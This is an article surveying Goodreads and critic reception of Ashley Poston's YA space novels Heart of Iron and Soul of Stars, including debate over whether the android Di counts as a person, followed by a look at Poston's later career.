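The second book disappointed many who had read both. At least six of the reviewers Goodreads shows first for the sequel clearly preferred the first book, *Heart of Iron*. Sara Saif had felt "actual PANGS" at having to wait for *Soul of Stars*, but couldn't recover the enchantment of the first book. Haley gave the sequel about three and a half stars, but liked it less the more she thought about it, so she lowered her rating to three and considered two. Cait Jacobs was the exception, giving the first book four stars and the second four and a half.

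### What readers liked and disliked in *Soul of Stars*

Even disappointed readers tend to like the crew. _persephone_ writes that Ana and Robb act like siblings in every scene they share, and calls these relationships the best thing in the book. Chloe was glad to see more of the rest of the crew, who had seemed in the background in *Heart of Iron*.

Chloe and Jacobs both praise Poston for giving the teenagers adults who help them. Siege is still the captain even though Ana is an empress, and Jacobs found it refreshing that saving the universe wasn't solely up to "a bunch of teenagers". Poston had meant readers to notice this. She told Brinkley in the LGBTQ Reads interview that parents in young adult fiction are usually dead, missing or "just not written on the page", and that she loved stories in which queer women are role models for the main characters.

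Readers also praise the range of characters. Brooke counts a gay couple, two lesbian couples, two non-binary characters and someone with a hearing aid. _persephone_ had worried that Poston would kill off a gay character, as writers often do, and was relieved that she didn't. Chloe liked that the queer characters "just were". This again is close to what Poston wanted, since she said Robb and Jax's story "isn't about their gayness". She had asked sensitivity readers, who check how a book portrays a group of people, to look at the two characters.

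Two readers of *Heart of Iron* differed over how it handles race. aliciasrealm thought it was cool that two of the leads are people of colour but called this "more window dressing than substantive representation". Destiny, who disliked most of the book, admired Poston for making such characters feel normal in their world. They may be describing the same thing, since Poston has fewer occasions to write about skin colour if people in the kingdom take little notice of it.

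The most common complaint about the sequel is that it is predictable. Amber J knew who the spy was right away. _persephone_ usually misses even obvious twists but guessed nearly all of them here, and adds that predictability was more excusable in *Heart of Iron* because it followed a familiar legend. Joanna Goodrich thinks Poston plants hints that are too specific and then repeats them, so the twists come as no surprise. But the plot repeatedly surprised a reader who posts as Chaos.

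Many readers also wanted a longer ending. Jean found the resolution between Ana and Di rushed and vague, and Layla Crowie thought the story needed a third book. Haley instead thought everything ended too neatly, and was annoyed that characters kept almost dying and then coming back. The unexplained Great Dark seems to have bothered readers less. Brooke still wasn't sure what it was at the end, wrote "but whatever" and gave the book four and a half stars.

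Di's long absence under the HIVE hurt the book's reception more. Aila had huge expectations of him that the novel never met. Sharon, who liked Di best of all the characters, called his chapters as Emperor "blah" and was relieved when he remembered who he was. In a sense the plot requires this, because readers are supposed to miss Di as Ana does. But he was many readers' favourite narrator, and for long stretches Poston replaced him with a duller one.

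### How many reviewers ask whether Di is a person?

Of the reviews that Goodreads shows first for *Soul of Stars*, 22 are by people who had read it, and only two of those touch on whether androids have souls, both in passing. Jacobs hesitates over calling Di a person, and Sharon brings up whether a robot can have feelings when comparing the books with other series.

Professional critics of the first book showed hardly more curiosity about the question. Krippner describes Di as Ana's sidekick and later calls the definition of humanity "a resounding theme", but doesn't elaborate. AudioFile's short review of the audiobook, reprinted by Barnes & Noble, puts quotation marks around "him" when it describes Ana looking for a way to fix Di. Kirkus calls Di her best friend without such hesitation.

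Readers of *Heart of Iron* had more to say, because they had to decide what they thought of the romance. Destiny reports that many people found the idea of a girl and a robot "really gross", but considered it the most interesting part of the book and most enjoyed watching Di learn to cope with emotions. Melanie disliked the romance at first and would have preferred a friendship, explaining that the problem was that Di "didn't feel things", rather than that he was a robot. This objection is more careful than disgust, but it no longer applies once Di's own chapters eventually show that he can feel.

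Ashley, who blogs at Nose Graze, listed the heroine Ana's love for Di, a robot, under the book's "awesome LGBT+" content, alongside the gay and lesbian couples. Their relationship isn't queer in the usual sense, but the list groups it with others that a less tolerant society might forbid. Of the relationships listed, only theirs includes a partner who is outlawed in the Iron Kingdom.

aliciasrealm's complaint has little to do with whether machines can love. Making the Dimitri figure an AI robot spoiled the romance, in this reader's view, because it ruled out a couple who start by disliking each other, and what Poston offered instead was "subpar". A human Di who had grown up with Ana would have caused the same disappointment. The sequel does turn the couple into enemies, though only after they have fallen in love, and aliciasrealm wasn't sure about reading it. The change might not have helped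 anyway, since Sharon, who had loved their friendship, found the romance exhausting once it became so full of anguish.

Most readers respond to Di as a character. Sharon loves that Siege is like a mother to him as well as to Robb, and doesn't question whether a machine can have a mother. But this affection isn't necessarily a judgement about what he is. A reviewer on LibraryThing, another site for cataloguing and reviewing books, names Di as a favourite and says the droid is almost always the one to love in science fiction. Destiny also calls EOS, the little can opener bot, "somehow the best part of the entire book".

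### Poston's later career

The duology was Poston's lesser-known work when she finished it. In August 2019, an interviewer at Nerds and Beyond who was a fan of *Geekerella*, her retelling of Cinderella at a science fiction convention, introduced the space novels as "her other series". Poston has since become much better known for adult romances with magical elements. The University of South Carolina (2026), where she studied, counts 17 books in 15 years and says these romances are her bestsellers. The author's note from her publisher, Penguin Random House, lists four of them, including *The Dead Romantics* and *The Seven Year Slip*, but neither *Heart of Iron* nor *Soul of Stars*.

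Poston's later success brings some readers back to the earlier books. The reader aliciasrealm came to *Heart of Iron* after enjoying *Geekerella* and the adult romances, and Open Road Media, which promotes discounted e-books, has advertised it at $2.99 as the work of a bestselling author. By March 2026, more than 30,000 Goodreads users had marked *Heart of Iron* as a book they wanted to read, compared with about 7,000 for its sequel, *Soul of Stars*, in February. Reviewers of the two novels don't mention any scholarship on them, and it is unclear whether any exists.

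Poston returned to space fiction in July 2026 with *Eyes Like Stars*, which Penguin Random House bills as the first *Star Wars* romance for young adults. It also begins a line of genre-focused *Star Wars* books, according to The Cosmic Circus' *‘Eyes Like Stars’ by Ashley Poston Book Review*. A LibraryThing reviewer had written that *Heart of Iron* kept reminding them of *Star Wars*, and Jami, on Goodreads, had complained about science fiction worlds with the same basic set-up.

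The new heroine, Ardent Quay, has lived all her life on her family's tour ship, which takes visitors to places such as the remains of Alderaan, the planet destroyed in the first film. She meets Sian, who is fleeing the First Order, the military regime of the later films, and he persuades her to let him stow away so he can return an artifact to the world it came from. Again, a girl who grew up on a ship falls for someone the authorities are hunting, but nothing in the publisher's description suggests that he is a machine.
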